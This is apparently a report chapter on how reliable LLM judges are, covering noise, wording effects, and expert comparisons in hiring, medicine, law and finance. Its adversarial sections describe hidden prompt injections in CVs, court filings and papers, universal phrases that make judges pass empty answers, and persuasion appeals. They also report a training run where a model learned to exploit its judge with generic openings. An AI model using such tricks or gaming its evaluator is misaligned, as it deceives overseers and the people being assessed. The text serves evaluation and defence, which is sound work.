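*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading commercial models of 2025 that have since been superseded. The researchers added typing errors, changed the spacing, put stray characters around the prompt and paraphrased the questions. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to individual words or spacing lowered Claude's accuracy by about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude's accuracy by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7.

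These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so they treat their estimate of prompt-related variance as an upper bound. They also asked the models for an answer letter, so the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues describe may have affected their results, and they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Their finding that a single change reorders the models in 63% of cases covers only the six open models in the study.

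The bank should include typing errors in its test because customers make them. It also needs a rule for which paraphrases are fair. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. The equivalent rule for the bank is to accept a paraphrase only if its policy requires the same warning in the answer. Under that rule, "What return might £5,000 bring me?" is a fair paraphrase of "What could I earn on £5,000?", but "How does the balanced fund work?" is not, because the chatbot can answer it without mentioning returns.

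### Telling a changed answer from a changed judgement

Suppose an outside auditor rewords both the bank's test questions and its judge's instructions, and gets a failure rate of 23% where the bank reported 10%. The bank suspects that the auditor's judge is stricter, while the auditor suspects that the chatbot handles the new questions badly. If both have stored the chatbot's answers, they can find out by running each judge on the other party's set, without using the chatbot again.

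| | Bank's judge instructions | Auditor's judge instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers to the bank's questions** | 10% | 12% |
| **Answers to the auditor's questions** | 16% | 23% |

Changing the questions raises the failure rate by 6 points with the bank's judge, and changing the judge's instructions raises it by 2 points on the bank's answers. If these effects added up, the auditor would have got 18%. The other 5 points appear only when both change. Perhaps the auditor's questions draw out more answers like "returns are never guaranteed", which the bank's instructions allow but the auditor's do not. The bank and the auditor can check this by reading the answers in the bottom row on which the judges differ.

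The table also shows that the effect of the questions is 6 points with the bank's judge and 11 with the auditor's, so nobody should report it as a single figure.

Two identical runs over 100 records typically differ by about 2.2 points at the judge's repeat flip rate of 4.8%, so the 2-point difference in the top row may be noise. The chatbot adds more noise because it may answer the same question differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in models' output to repeated sampling with the same prompt. Creative tasks leave more freedom than a question about a fund, but the bank still needs a repeat baseline for its chatbot.

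For pass/fail verdicts, the two sources of noise are easy to separate. If a question leads to a PASS with probability *p*, counting the randomness of both the chatbot and the judge, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is twice the variance of the verdict, and the total variance is the sum of the judge's average variance on a fixed answer and the variance caused by changing answers. The flip rates therefore add up too:

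flip rate of the whole process = judge's flip rate on stored answers + flip rate added by the chatbot

The bank would measure these in order:

1. It sends the stored answers to the judge again, and 4.8% of verdicts change.
2. It sends the original questions to the chatbot again and judges the new answers. Now 8.0% of verdicts change, so the chatbot's own variation adds 3.2 points.
3. It sends reworded questions, and 14.0% of verdicts differ from those for the original questions. If repeating the reworded questions also gives a flip rate of 8.0%, the rewording adds 6.0 points.

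The bank's judge receives the question along with the answer, so rewording the question changes the judge's input even if the chatbot's answer is identical, which can distort this comparison. The bank can avoid this by always giving the judge the original question. To measure the effect, it can give the judge one stored answer with each version of the question in turn.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) used the same approach in medical imaging. One model call described an image classifier's output in words, and a second call judged the text. Repeating both calls 20 times gave a standard deviation of 0.09 in the judge's score, about as much as the researchers had seen between separately trained classifiers. When they kept the text fixed and repeated only the judging, the standard deviation was 0.05. They attribute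 39% of the variance to the judge and 61% to the writing, although the rounded figures put the judge's share nearer 31%. Without this check, they could have mistaken noise from the two calls for a difference between classifiers.

The balance may differ with a stronger chatbot. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that more capable models gave more consistent answers when asked again, while differences between judges remained large. When Messing had three judges rate the same 141 stored replies for safety, differences related to the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated result.

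### Changing the layout, wording or length of an answer

The bank can also edit the stored answers to test whether style affects the judge's assessments. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that the research organisation RAND has published for this. The software has a language model write altered versions of the answers, which a person can accept, edit or reject before they go to the judge.

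Some alterations should change the verdict. In the "label flip" test, the software rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict is reversed, for example by making the answer clearly break the rubric, while keeping its topic and structure. The verdict should stay the same when the software adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases the text, or makes it longer or shorter with the same content. The software also submits unaltered duplicates to measure the judge's noise.

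Dev and colleagues tried this on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama model. Persuade consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6, while for HarmBench and FORTRESS the judges give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply is harmful. The table shows the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
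| Unaltered duplicates | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (average of three changes) | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 48% | not reported | 73% |
| Label flip | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Only the HarmBench results fit well with the researchers' conclusion that changes in formatting harm reliability more than changes in wording. On Persuade, in the first row, the judges did slightly better after layout changes than on unaltered essays, so their low score for layout mostly reflects trouble grading the essays at all. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing harmed reliability far more than layout changes did.

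Each test also had only about ten items, so one verdict could move a judge's score by ten points. Because the scores measure agreement with an expected verdict, they don't show how often a judge changed its verdict.

The rewritten answers may be partly to blame for the label-flip results, which are close to the 50% a coin toss would get on a yes-or-no question. Reversing a refusal means writing harmful content, which the model that made the alterations might have declined to do. In a related test on records of AI agents, the researchers had to correct 14 of 16 altered records by hand, mainly because of that problem. They accepted the HarmBench and FORTRESS alterations without edits.

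The software is still useful to a bank that changes its counting method. The bank should run several hundred answers and measure how often a judge's verdict on an altered answer differs from the same judge's verdict on the original. It should then subtract the rate at which verdicts change when identical requests are repeated.

### When added style changes a safety verdict

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) left every reply unchanged and added a fixed passage before or after it to make it sound more responsible or more dangerous. This avoided the question of whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. The researchers wrote the passages by hand, in ordinary sentences. The section "Testing text written to influence the judge" covers text tailored to a particular judge.

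The test used nine passages and eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection. One judge was a keyword filter, included for comparison. Two others were the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with different rubrics. For each judge, the table shows the largest effect any passage had on harmful replies, as a share of those the judge had correctly labelled unsafe.

| Judge | Replies with differing verdicts in three identical requests | Largest share of correct verdicts that changed to "safe" |
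|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the judges changed few of their verdicts. The two exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, a model built specifically to filter harmful content, and different passages affected them most. The passage that most often misled GPT-4o-mini had less than half as much effect on Llama Guard, and the passage that worked best on Llama Guard changed only 1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. A bank therefore can't assume from testing one judge that another will respond the same way.

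Taking the majority of three verdicts did not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues tried it, GPT-4o-mini's figure fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. With the added passage, 10% of replies also got differing verdicts across three identical requests, compared with 0.5% without it. A team that measures noise only on the original answers would miss this inconsistency.

The passages with the largest effects changed the tone but also added a claim that a judge might take into account. Passages that added only commentary changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard's. Both rates are above the judges' noise, but the researchers call the result suggestive because the direction of the changes did not pass their stricter statistical test.

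Two people reviewed a sample of 100 flips to check that they were real errors, and confirmed 90. About half of the sample came from the keyword filter, so the overall figure is weaker evidence about LLM judges than it seems. The result for harmful replies is more convincing, because the reviewers confirmed all 44 flips in which a harmful reply passed as safe. The ten unconfirmed cases were all supposed refusals that turned out to contain harmful content. One reviewer was a study author, and the other saw only 40 of the 145 items in the wider check.

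Replacing the general rubric with a shorter, content-only one cut the largest effect from 19.9% to 1.7%. The general rubric already included an instruction to judge content rather than tone, and a warning about the kind of reply that misled GPT-4o-mini. Under the content-only rubric, the model had to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and look only for specific harmful content that someone could act on. Because the researchers replaced the whole rubric, they can't tell which part of the new wording helped. They also tested no large frontier models as judges, and the replies came from models that were already old.

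A bank could have the same problem when it updates its chatbot. Suppose the old and new versions each omit the warning in 10% of answers, but the new one begins every answer with a careful-sounding sentence. If that sentence leads the judge to pass a fifth of the failing answers, the reported failure rate drops from 10% to 8%, although customers are no better informed.

To test for this, the team can take stored answers from the old version, including extra failing ones, and run the judge several times on each answer with and without the new opening. A compliance officer should read the opening first, because a sentence about being careful with money might contain the required warning, in which case a changed verdict would be correct.

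## Testing text written to influence the judge

Zhou and colleagues fixed their added passages in advance, and the passages had little effect on most judges. A supplier or job applicant who wants a particular verdict would drop a passage that failed and try another. This selection distinguishes adversarial phrasing from chance variation, and it makes an average flip rate a poor measure of the risk.

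Suppose a judge wrongly passes about 1% of the versions of a failing answer, depending on small details of wording. A supplier that submits one version has a 1% chance of a wrong pass. If it can submit 100 independently worded versions and see each verdict, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if none of them is cleverly written.

### Who has a reason to try

Courts have already faced such attempts. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), a plaintiff in a US case used white 3-point type to hide instructions telling any AI that read his filing to side with him. The judge took away his right to file electronically. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports the first such case at Brazil's Supreme Court, where a lawyer admitted the tactic. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined him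 5,000 reais, according to *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026).

Job applicants have a similar motive, and so does a supplier whose chatbot must pass a bank's evaluation before the bank will buy it. The bank's own developers may have one too, if they need a low failure rate to release a new version.

Training reinforces any output that earns a reward, so when an LLM judge assigns the reward, a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model they were training stopped solving problems and began to produce very short, generic openings, which the judge marked as correct.

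### Hidden instructions and hidden keywords

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs for text that software can extract but a person cannot see. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. They call this a lower bound, but about 14% of the flags were false alarms, so the true share could also be slightly lower.

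In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, applicants had hidden extra content, such as lists of skills, but no instructions. In the dataset with the longest history, the share of flagged CVs was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, so many of these applicants were probably trying to influence older keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. *PhantomLint* (2025), which looked specifically for hidden prompts, found many in CVs, and almost all of them were instructions to recommend the candidate. An employer that tests only for hidden instructions would miss the extra content found in most of the flagged CVs.

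The effect of hidden instructions varies widely. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a rise in average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in the paper's own test, hidden prompts changed nothing when the model had been told to write a critical review. In a small test described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o reviewed two rejected papers containing a hidden request for praise. The request had no demonstrable effect because GPT-4o rated the papers very highly without it. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) included more recent judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly resistant but still drifted towards acceptance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave consistently higher scores.

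Text can influence the judge without being hidden or giving an order. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added subtle self-promotion that mentioned no new qualifications. This reliably improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were similar and few others did the same. It worked less well when candidates differed in quality, although it sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Employers should therefore test with closely matched résumés, where a small advantage also decides who gets an interview.

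### Phrases that raise the score of any answer

Raina, Liusie and Gales (*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, 2024) searched for universal phrases, which raise a judge's score for almost any answer. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) obtained high win rates from "null models", which return the same reply to every question.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten very short replies that contained no answer. Each judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. The table shows how often judges accepted these replies on a benchmark covering many subjects.

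| Judge | Average of the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

General-Verifier, a model built for this task, looks more than twice as safe as GPT-4o on average, but the two are almost equally vulnerable to someone who knows the most successful reply.

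The test is harsher than most real situations because the phrase replaced the whole answer. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found in *AdvJudge-Zero* that such phrases usually work much less often when someone adds them to a complete wrong answer, as a supplier would.

### Appeals to authority, effort and consistency

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 LLM judges incorrect maths solutions with added appeals. Some appeals were claims that an expert had checked the work, that most people agreed with it, or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Others mentioned the author's effort. The researchers conclude that every judge was vulnerable.

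Their detailed results for GPT-4o are more mixed. Its scores rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark and fell in the other 28. On average, the appeals lowered its scores by about 0.7%. Claiming that most people agreed lowered scores on all six benchmarks, but appealing to the author's effort raised them on five. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that persuasion doesn't work on GPT-4o, even though an applicant could choose an appeal that does.

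Combining appeals had a larger effect. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the most effective pair raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The largest increase was from 3.02 to 3.34 on a scale of 0 to 5. A change of that size matters mainly for work close to the pass mark.

### Comparing fixed attacks with optimised text

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 15 attacks on 13 models. The attacker could change only their own submission. Eight attacks used fixed changes, such as inserted instructions or false claims about the evaluation. The other seven searched for effective text, some using feedback from the judge or access to a model's internal calculations.

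The researchers started with answers that people had confirmed were poor. On translations, the strongest attack combined several fixed templates and succeeded 94.6% of the time against four judges that scored one answer at a time. They counted an attack as successful whenever the change in the judge's score exceeded the change in the answer's measured quality. Added text can lower the measured quality, so an attack can count as successful even if the judge's score stays the same.

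Under this definition, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, but their average effect was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. A bank should count the failing answers that an attack moves above the bank's pass mark, which could be far fewer than the successful attacks.

Under the strongest attack, judges choosing between the poor answer and a good reference answer failed to pick the good one 51.1% of the time. That figure includes mistakes they would have made without an attack. It is also close to the 50% failure rate of a judge that always picks the same position, since the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

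Judges were easier to mislead on open-ended work. Across three attacks, they failed to prefer the reference answer in about 70% of comparisons for text summaries, but in only 28% to 31% for logic, maths and factual knowledge. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that partly subjective criteria, such as fluency, make manipulation harder to distinguish from quality.

In a limited search, optimised text did not generally do better than fixed templates. Text optimised using one model's internals often failed on other models, and the combined template was the strongest attack on all four judges. A supplier may therefore need no special knowledge of the bank's judge to influence it, though someone with more time might find a stronger attack.

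The prompt also affects how easily a judge can be misled. Under one attack, the small model Mistral-7B failed in 37.5% of comparisons with a simple prompt and 96.3% with a longer, widely used one. With a new prompt that the researchers tuned, it failed in 14.2%. But OpenChat, the model they used for the tuning, failed in 6.1% of attacks with the new prompt and 2.1% with the longer existing one, which contradicts their claim that the new prompt consistently outperforms existing ones. A bank that rewords its judge's instructions should repeat its adversarial tests, even if the new wording doesn't change any ordinary verdicts.

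### Judging answers that an attack produced

A judge can also go wrong when the attack targets the system under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined replies from four open models that researchers had attacked using five methods for eliciting harmful content. People labelled 6,642 replies. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised safety judges were right slightly more than half the time.

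The sample was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded obvious refusals. The four judges also date from 2024 or earlier. The finding therefore doesn't mean that current safety judges perform at chance on all replies.

The first judge's mistakes are more worrying. Of the replies it flagged, people rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so 78% of the flags in the sample were false alarms. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but the counts fit its description of the labels.)

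One attack method tried up to 10,000 variations of a request and counted as successful if the judge flagged any of the replies. In one example, it had the highest reported success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. So many attempts produced replies that the judge flagged by mistake, even though nobody had set out to deceive it.

The same could happen if the bank paid testers for each question that made its chatbot omit the investment warning. The testers would collect the judge's errors along with the chatbot's. The researchers recommend gathering several flagged replies for each request. The bank should also have a person confirm the failures before it reports them.

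### Defences and their false alarms

The table shows seven of the eight defences that Li, Xu and colleagues tested on translations. For defences that reject suspicious text, the last column gives the share of honest answers they accepted. For the others, it measures how well they preserved the judge's scores for honest answers.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest answers accepted or scores preserved |
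|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| Split words into unusual pieces | 17% | 30% |
| Reject answers with improbable passages | 22% | 40% |
| Ask another model to detect attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Reject answers that are improbable overall | 28% | 43% |
| Mark where the judged text begins and ends | 61% | 93% |
| Add a warning to the judge's instructions | 62% | 93% |
| Repeat the instructions after the judged text | 64% | 92% |

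The defences that did not reject honest answers also failed to stop the attacks. Asking another model to check the answers gave the best balance, but it still rejected a third of the honest ones. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about 1,650 people if an employer received 5,000 applications, 50 of which contained hidden text.

General-purpose detectors did no better on real CVs. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector caught seven of the 100, another caught five, and the third caught 87 but flagged more than 90% of all the CVs.

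Their own detectors compare the visible page with the text that software extracts. One cost about $0.0001 per file and was right about 86% of the time when it flagged a CV. The other cost $0.0134 per file and was right about 93% of the time. The false alarms included decorative text and watermark fragments, so a recruiter should look at a flagged CV before anyone rejects it. An employer could also avoid much of the problem by giving the judge only the text visible on the page. Neither method would stop the visible self-promotion that Baxi and colleagues tested.

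Simple changes to how the judge works are unreliable too. Zhao and colleagues found that majority votes and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably stop empty replies and sometimes made matters worse. Hwang and colleagues told a judge to ignore persuasion, which weakened some appeals but not others. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that combining several defences helped but still let attacks through.

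Retraining the judge is more promising for an organisation that runs its own model. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 reply openings with no substance, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. The smaller of their two retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test replies and still agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.90). The larger one accepted up to about 5% on one benchmark.

A judge that resists known phrases may still fail on new ones, so a supplier's results on the training phrases alone are weak evidence of reliability. When Li, Wu and Liu tested a retrained judge from Zhao and colleagues with newly discovered phrases, at least one phrase worked on 2% to 10% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark. They also retrained another judge, Omni-Judge. Its error rate fell from 99% to 0% on the phrases used for training, but on a separate collection found with other model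 families it was 32%, no better than before. Training on a more varied set of phrases reduced this to 10%.

### Running an adversarial test

The employer should first write a threat model stating who might try to influence the judge, what they know, what they can change and what feedback they get. A supplier that can run its chatbot against the bank's judge every day can search thoroughly for wording that influences it, while an applicant who submits one CV and hears back a month later can barely search at all.

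The employer could then proceed as follows:

1. It collects CVs that recruiters agree should be rejected, including many that only just fall short, and a separate group of honest CVs to measure false alarms.
2. It appoints a tester who did not write the prompt or the defences and whose pay doesn't depend on the result. The tester receives the exact prompt and a description of the defences.
3. It fixes the search budget in advance, for example 4,000 requests and five working days. Finding no successful attack in 50 attempts would mean very little.
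4. The tester develops attacks on one set of CVs and measures them on another. Some attacks must be of kinds that the people who built the defences have never seen.
5. The tester repeats the measurement with harmless added sentences of similar length, so that the employer can see how many wrong passes come from ordinary instability.

The last step matters because a worst-case measure also includes random errors. If each run has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing a CV, about 18% of CVs will wrongly pass at least once in 20 runs, even without an attack.

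Suppose the tester adds each of 20 attack texts to 200 CVs that should fail, then does the same with 20 harmless texts. The results might look like this:

| Measure of wrong passes | Attack texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 4,000 verdicts | 4% | 1% |
| Most successful single text | 15% | 2.5% |
| CVs that pass with at least one text | 31% | 9% |

The average applies to an applicant who picks one of the attack texts at random. The 15% is closer to the risk if the best text spreads online and everyone copies it, provided the tester chose that text using other CVs. The 31% applies to an applicant who can try all 20 texts on their own CV and see the verdicts. The employer should report all three figures and base its acceptance limit on the one that matches its threat model.

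The report should also list the kinds of attack and the budget. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* treats its robustness figures as valid only for a fixed family of attacks and a fixed protocol. A test with no successful attacks does not show that the judge would resist an applicant with a better attack or a larger budget. The published rates also do not carry over to a judge in use today, since newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested.

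### Whether to publish the judge's prompt

An auditor needs the exact prompt to repeat an evaluation. But a supplier with the same prompt can build a copy of the judge, because any paying customer can usually use the underlying model. The supplier could then test thousands of versions of its answers on the copy without the bank noticing.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check whether it matches the policy and find weaknesses that the bank missed. It also lets the people being judged see how the employer or bank applies its criteria to them. Keeping the prompt secret offers limited protection, since the strongest attack in the comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues used fixed templates and needed no feedback from the judge.

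The same researchers tested a commercial judging service from Alibaba, whose prompts and defences are secret. Several standard attacks barely changed the scores. They then ran a search guided only by the scores the service returned, and made further changes that left the submission's errors in place. Some versions of the flawed answer scored around 8 out of 10. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that describes an earlier version of the work, presents this as proof that commercial systems with active defences remain exposed. The revised paper is more cautious and presents a single example in which the scores rose and fell erratically. For some versions, the overall score from one of the two services fell to about 1.

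The example also supports withholding the prompt, because the attack required repeated access to the service, which an operator can limit and monitor. The operator cannot limit or monitor how a supplier uses a private copy of the judge. It is unclear how much protection secrecy adds, because Li, Xu and colleagues did not test attackers who know the defences.

The decision to publish the judge prompt should therefore depend on who could exploit it. A research group has little reason to keep the prompt secret if it judges stored answers from models that nobody will change in response. An employer screening applicants has more reason to keep it secret. The employer can still publish the rubric, the error rates and the results of its adversarial test. It can also give auditors the prompt and attack texts in confidence (see "Recording the evaluation so that an auditor can repeat it"), and release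 the prompt once it is no longer in use.

Limiting feedback may protect the judge more than hiding its prompt. The employer can return only a final decision instead of a detailed score and limit how often anyone may resubmit. The employer should still assume that the prompt will leak, so the tester has to see it. If the judge passes its adversarial test only while the prompt is secret, a single leak would invalidate the result.

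## Checking the judge against experts in hiring, medicine, law and finance

A judge could pass every test of repetition and rewording and still apply the bank's policy wrongly. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, and two of the most consistent judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B (described earlier), had a marked bias toward answers in one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for agreement with itself but picked the answer in one position about 63% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias, so a good result for one model is no evidence about another in the same family.

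On MT-Bench, the study's judges matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51, which is 34 to 41 points lower. As explained earlier, chance agreement accounts for only part of that gap, because the two figures apparently treat ties differently. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always better, the average gap was 10 points, close to what chance agreement alone would produce. A supplier that advertises "85% agreement with humans" should therefore also report the kappa and how it handled ties.

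General benchmarks are also a poor guide to how a judge will do on a particular policy. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Studies in regulated fields come closer to real use. Some test LLMs as judges, while others test LLMs that answer medical or legal questions themselves. The latter show how much wording can matter in a field, but they do not measure a judge's error rate. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those tested.

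### Hiring: steady verdicts, changing reasons

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) examined whether judges that repeat a verdict also repeat their reasons for it. Shergadwala works at Workday, which sells human resources software. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented employee profiles. The same four models then judged each text by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it stayed within 200 words or had a constructive tone. Every judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero. Average agreement between runs was at least 99.3% for each group of questions.

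To measure the stability of the reasons, Shergadwala proceeded as follows:

1. A script pulls the core out of each explanation. For a word limit this is the number cited, for a required phrase it is the quoted words, and for a criterion such as tone it is the main assertion.
2. A small language model converts each extract into a list of numbers, so that extracts with similar meanings get similar lists.
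3. A clustering program groups extracts that are nearly identical. The threshold is strict enough to separate "155" from "156".
4. The score is the share of runs in the largest group. If a judge cites 185 words in 40 of 90 runs and various other counts in the rest, the score is 44%.

The average score was 19% for the 200-word limit, 30% for a second word limit, and 35% for whether a career statement felt action-oriented. The score was 99% when the judge only had to find a specific phrase.

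The word counts are the most convincing result because a text has only one length, so most of the counts cited must have been wrong. The 35% is harder to interpret because a judge might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and both words could be in the text and support the verdict. The strict threshold may also count a rephrased reason as a new one.

Reasons matter to an auditor because reading them is the quickest way to check a verdict. Suppose the judge correctly passes a review, but its recorded reason is that the review has 185 words, and the auditor counts 160. The auditor then has cause to doubt every other explanation in the file. An employer that has to explain a rejection (see "Deciding how repeatable the evaluation must be") would be in an even worse position if it gave the applicant an invented reason. Shergadwala recommends checking anything countable with ordinary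 code (see "Making verdicts less dependent on wording").

The study did not check whether any verdict was right. Where nearly every text passes, a judge that always answered yes would look just as stable. The study also tested judges on software-written text, not CVs. Its models were old even for early 2026, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

### Medicine: clinical judges and physicians

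Medicine has by far the most comparisons with experts. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores of written answers to clinical cases. They gave the published scoring rubrics to several judges and used the physicians' agreement with one another as the standard to meet. The table shows the best of three commercial judges on each task.

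| Task | Physicians with each other | Best commercial judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NEJM case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Picking the best judge after seeing the results overstates how well the judges would perform in practice, because a hospital has to choose one in advance. On the landmark cases, which use a 19-point scale, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. The judges' harshness also varied between sets of cases. Claude's average score was 17 percentage points below the physicians' average on the case conferences but 4 points above it on the emergency cases, so a fixed correction would not have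 helped.

The researchers got better results by training a small open model on physician scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement rose from 82% to 92% on the case conferences and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on the Healer cases from 76% to 67%.

A judge can agree with physicians even if the rubric they share is flawed. When the trained judge scored its answers, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of five management questions after being given no more than 50 tokens of the case. Buckley and colleagues suspect that some rubrics reward good guesses. A judge trained to score as physicians do would reproduce that weakness.

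Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, reached a more negative conclusion. They compared six open-weight models with clinical experts on documents from a German university hospital, where data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside providers. Replacing the experts with a judge changed 57.2% of the quality categories and 41.7% of the winners in pairwise comparisons, and left 10.2% of clinical errors undetected.

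That last figure is close to a best case. Across models and prompts, the judges found between 13% and 90% of the errors in letters to patients. The configuration that found 90% had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts (0.52, against a median of about 0.84), so a hospital that chose its judge by overall agreement would have rejected it. Its agreement was presumably low because it raised many false alarms.

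Pakull and colleagues also showed the judges pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, in both orders. The judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices when the order changed. All six reversed in favour of the model's summary more often than the human one.

A judge can match clinicians almost perfectly on one category and miss another entirely. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three judges read 95 conversations and recorded whether a model gave in to a simulated emergency patient, properly refused or avoided the issue. For giving in, the panel's kappa was 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other. But the panel never used the "avoided" label, which one physician gave to 5 conversations and the other to 10. Reporting only the agreement on giving in would hide the panel's failure to detect evasion.

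Judges can also be too lenient about uncertainty. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which used a sample of only 50 items, four judges approved more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did. The extra approvals were concentrated in cases with too little clinical information for a firm answer.

Other results are encouraging. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.85 on answers to real patients' questions about surgery. The judge and the physicians used the same four clearly defined categories. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong judges came close to the level of agreement among physicians, though they rarely abstained when uncertain.

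The review *Artificial Authority* offers a plausible explanation for the spread: judges do well when the rubric concerns something observable in the text, but even physicians disagree about subtler qualities such as empathy or potential harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. Under that recommendation, the bank would test its judge on "makes the risk clear" even if the judge had done well on "mentions past returns".

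### Rewording clinical questions

Several studies test how models answer clinical questions when the wording changes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changed the tone and style of descriptions used in triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers kept only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions, to exclude rewrites that had altered the medical content. An uncertain tone still lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 96.0% to 86.6% on one task. Colourful language lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on another from 78.5% to 67.1%.

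More recent models did better in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which paraphrased patients' stated values in treatment decisions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials on average, which was not distinguishable from the 3% seen when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the patient's values changed the decisions sharply, as it should.

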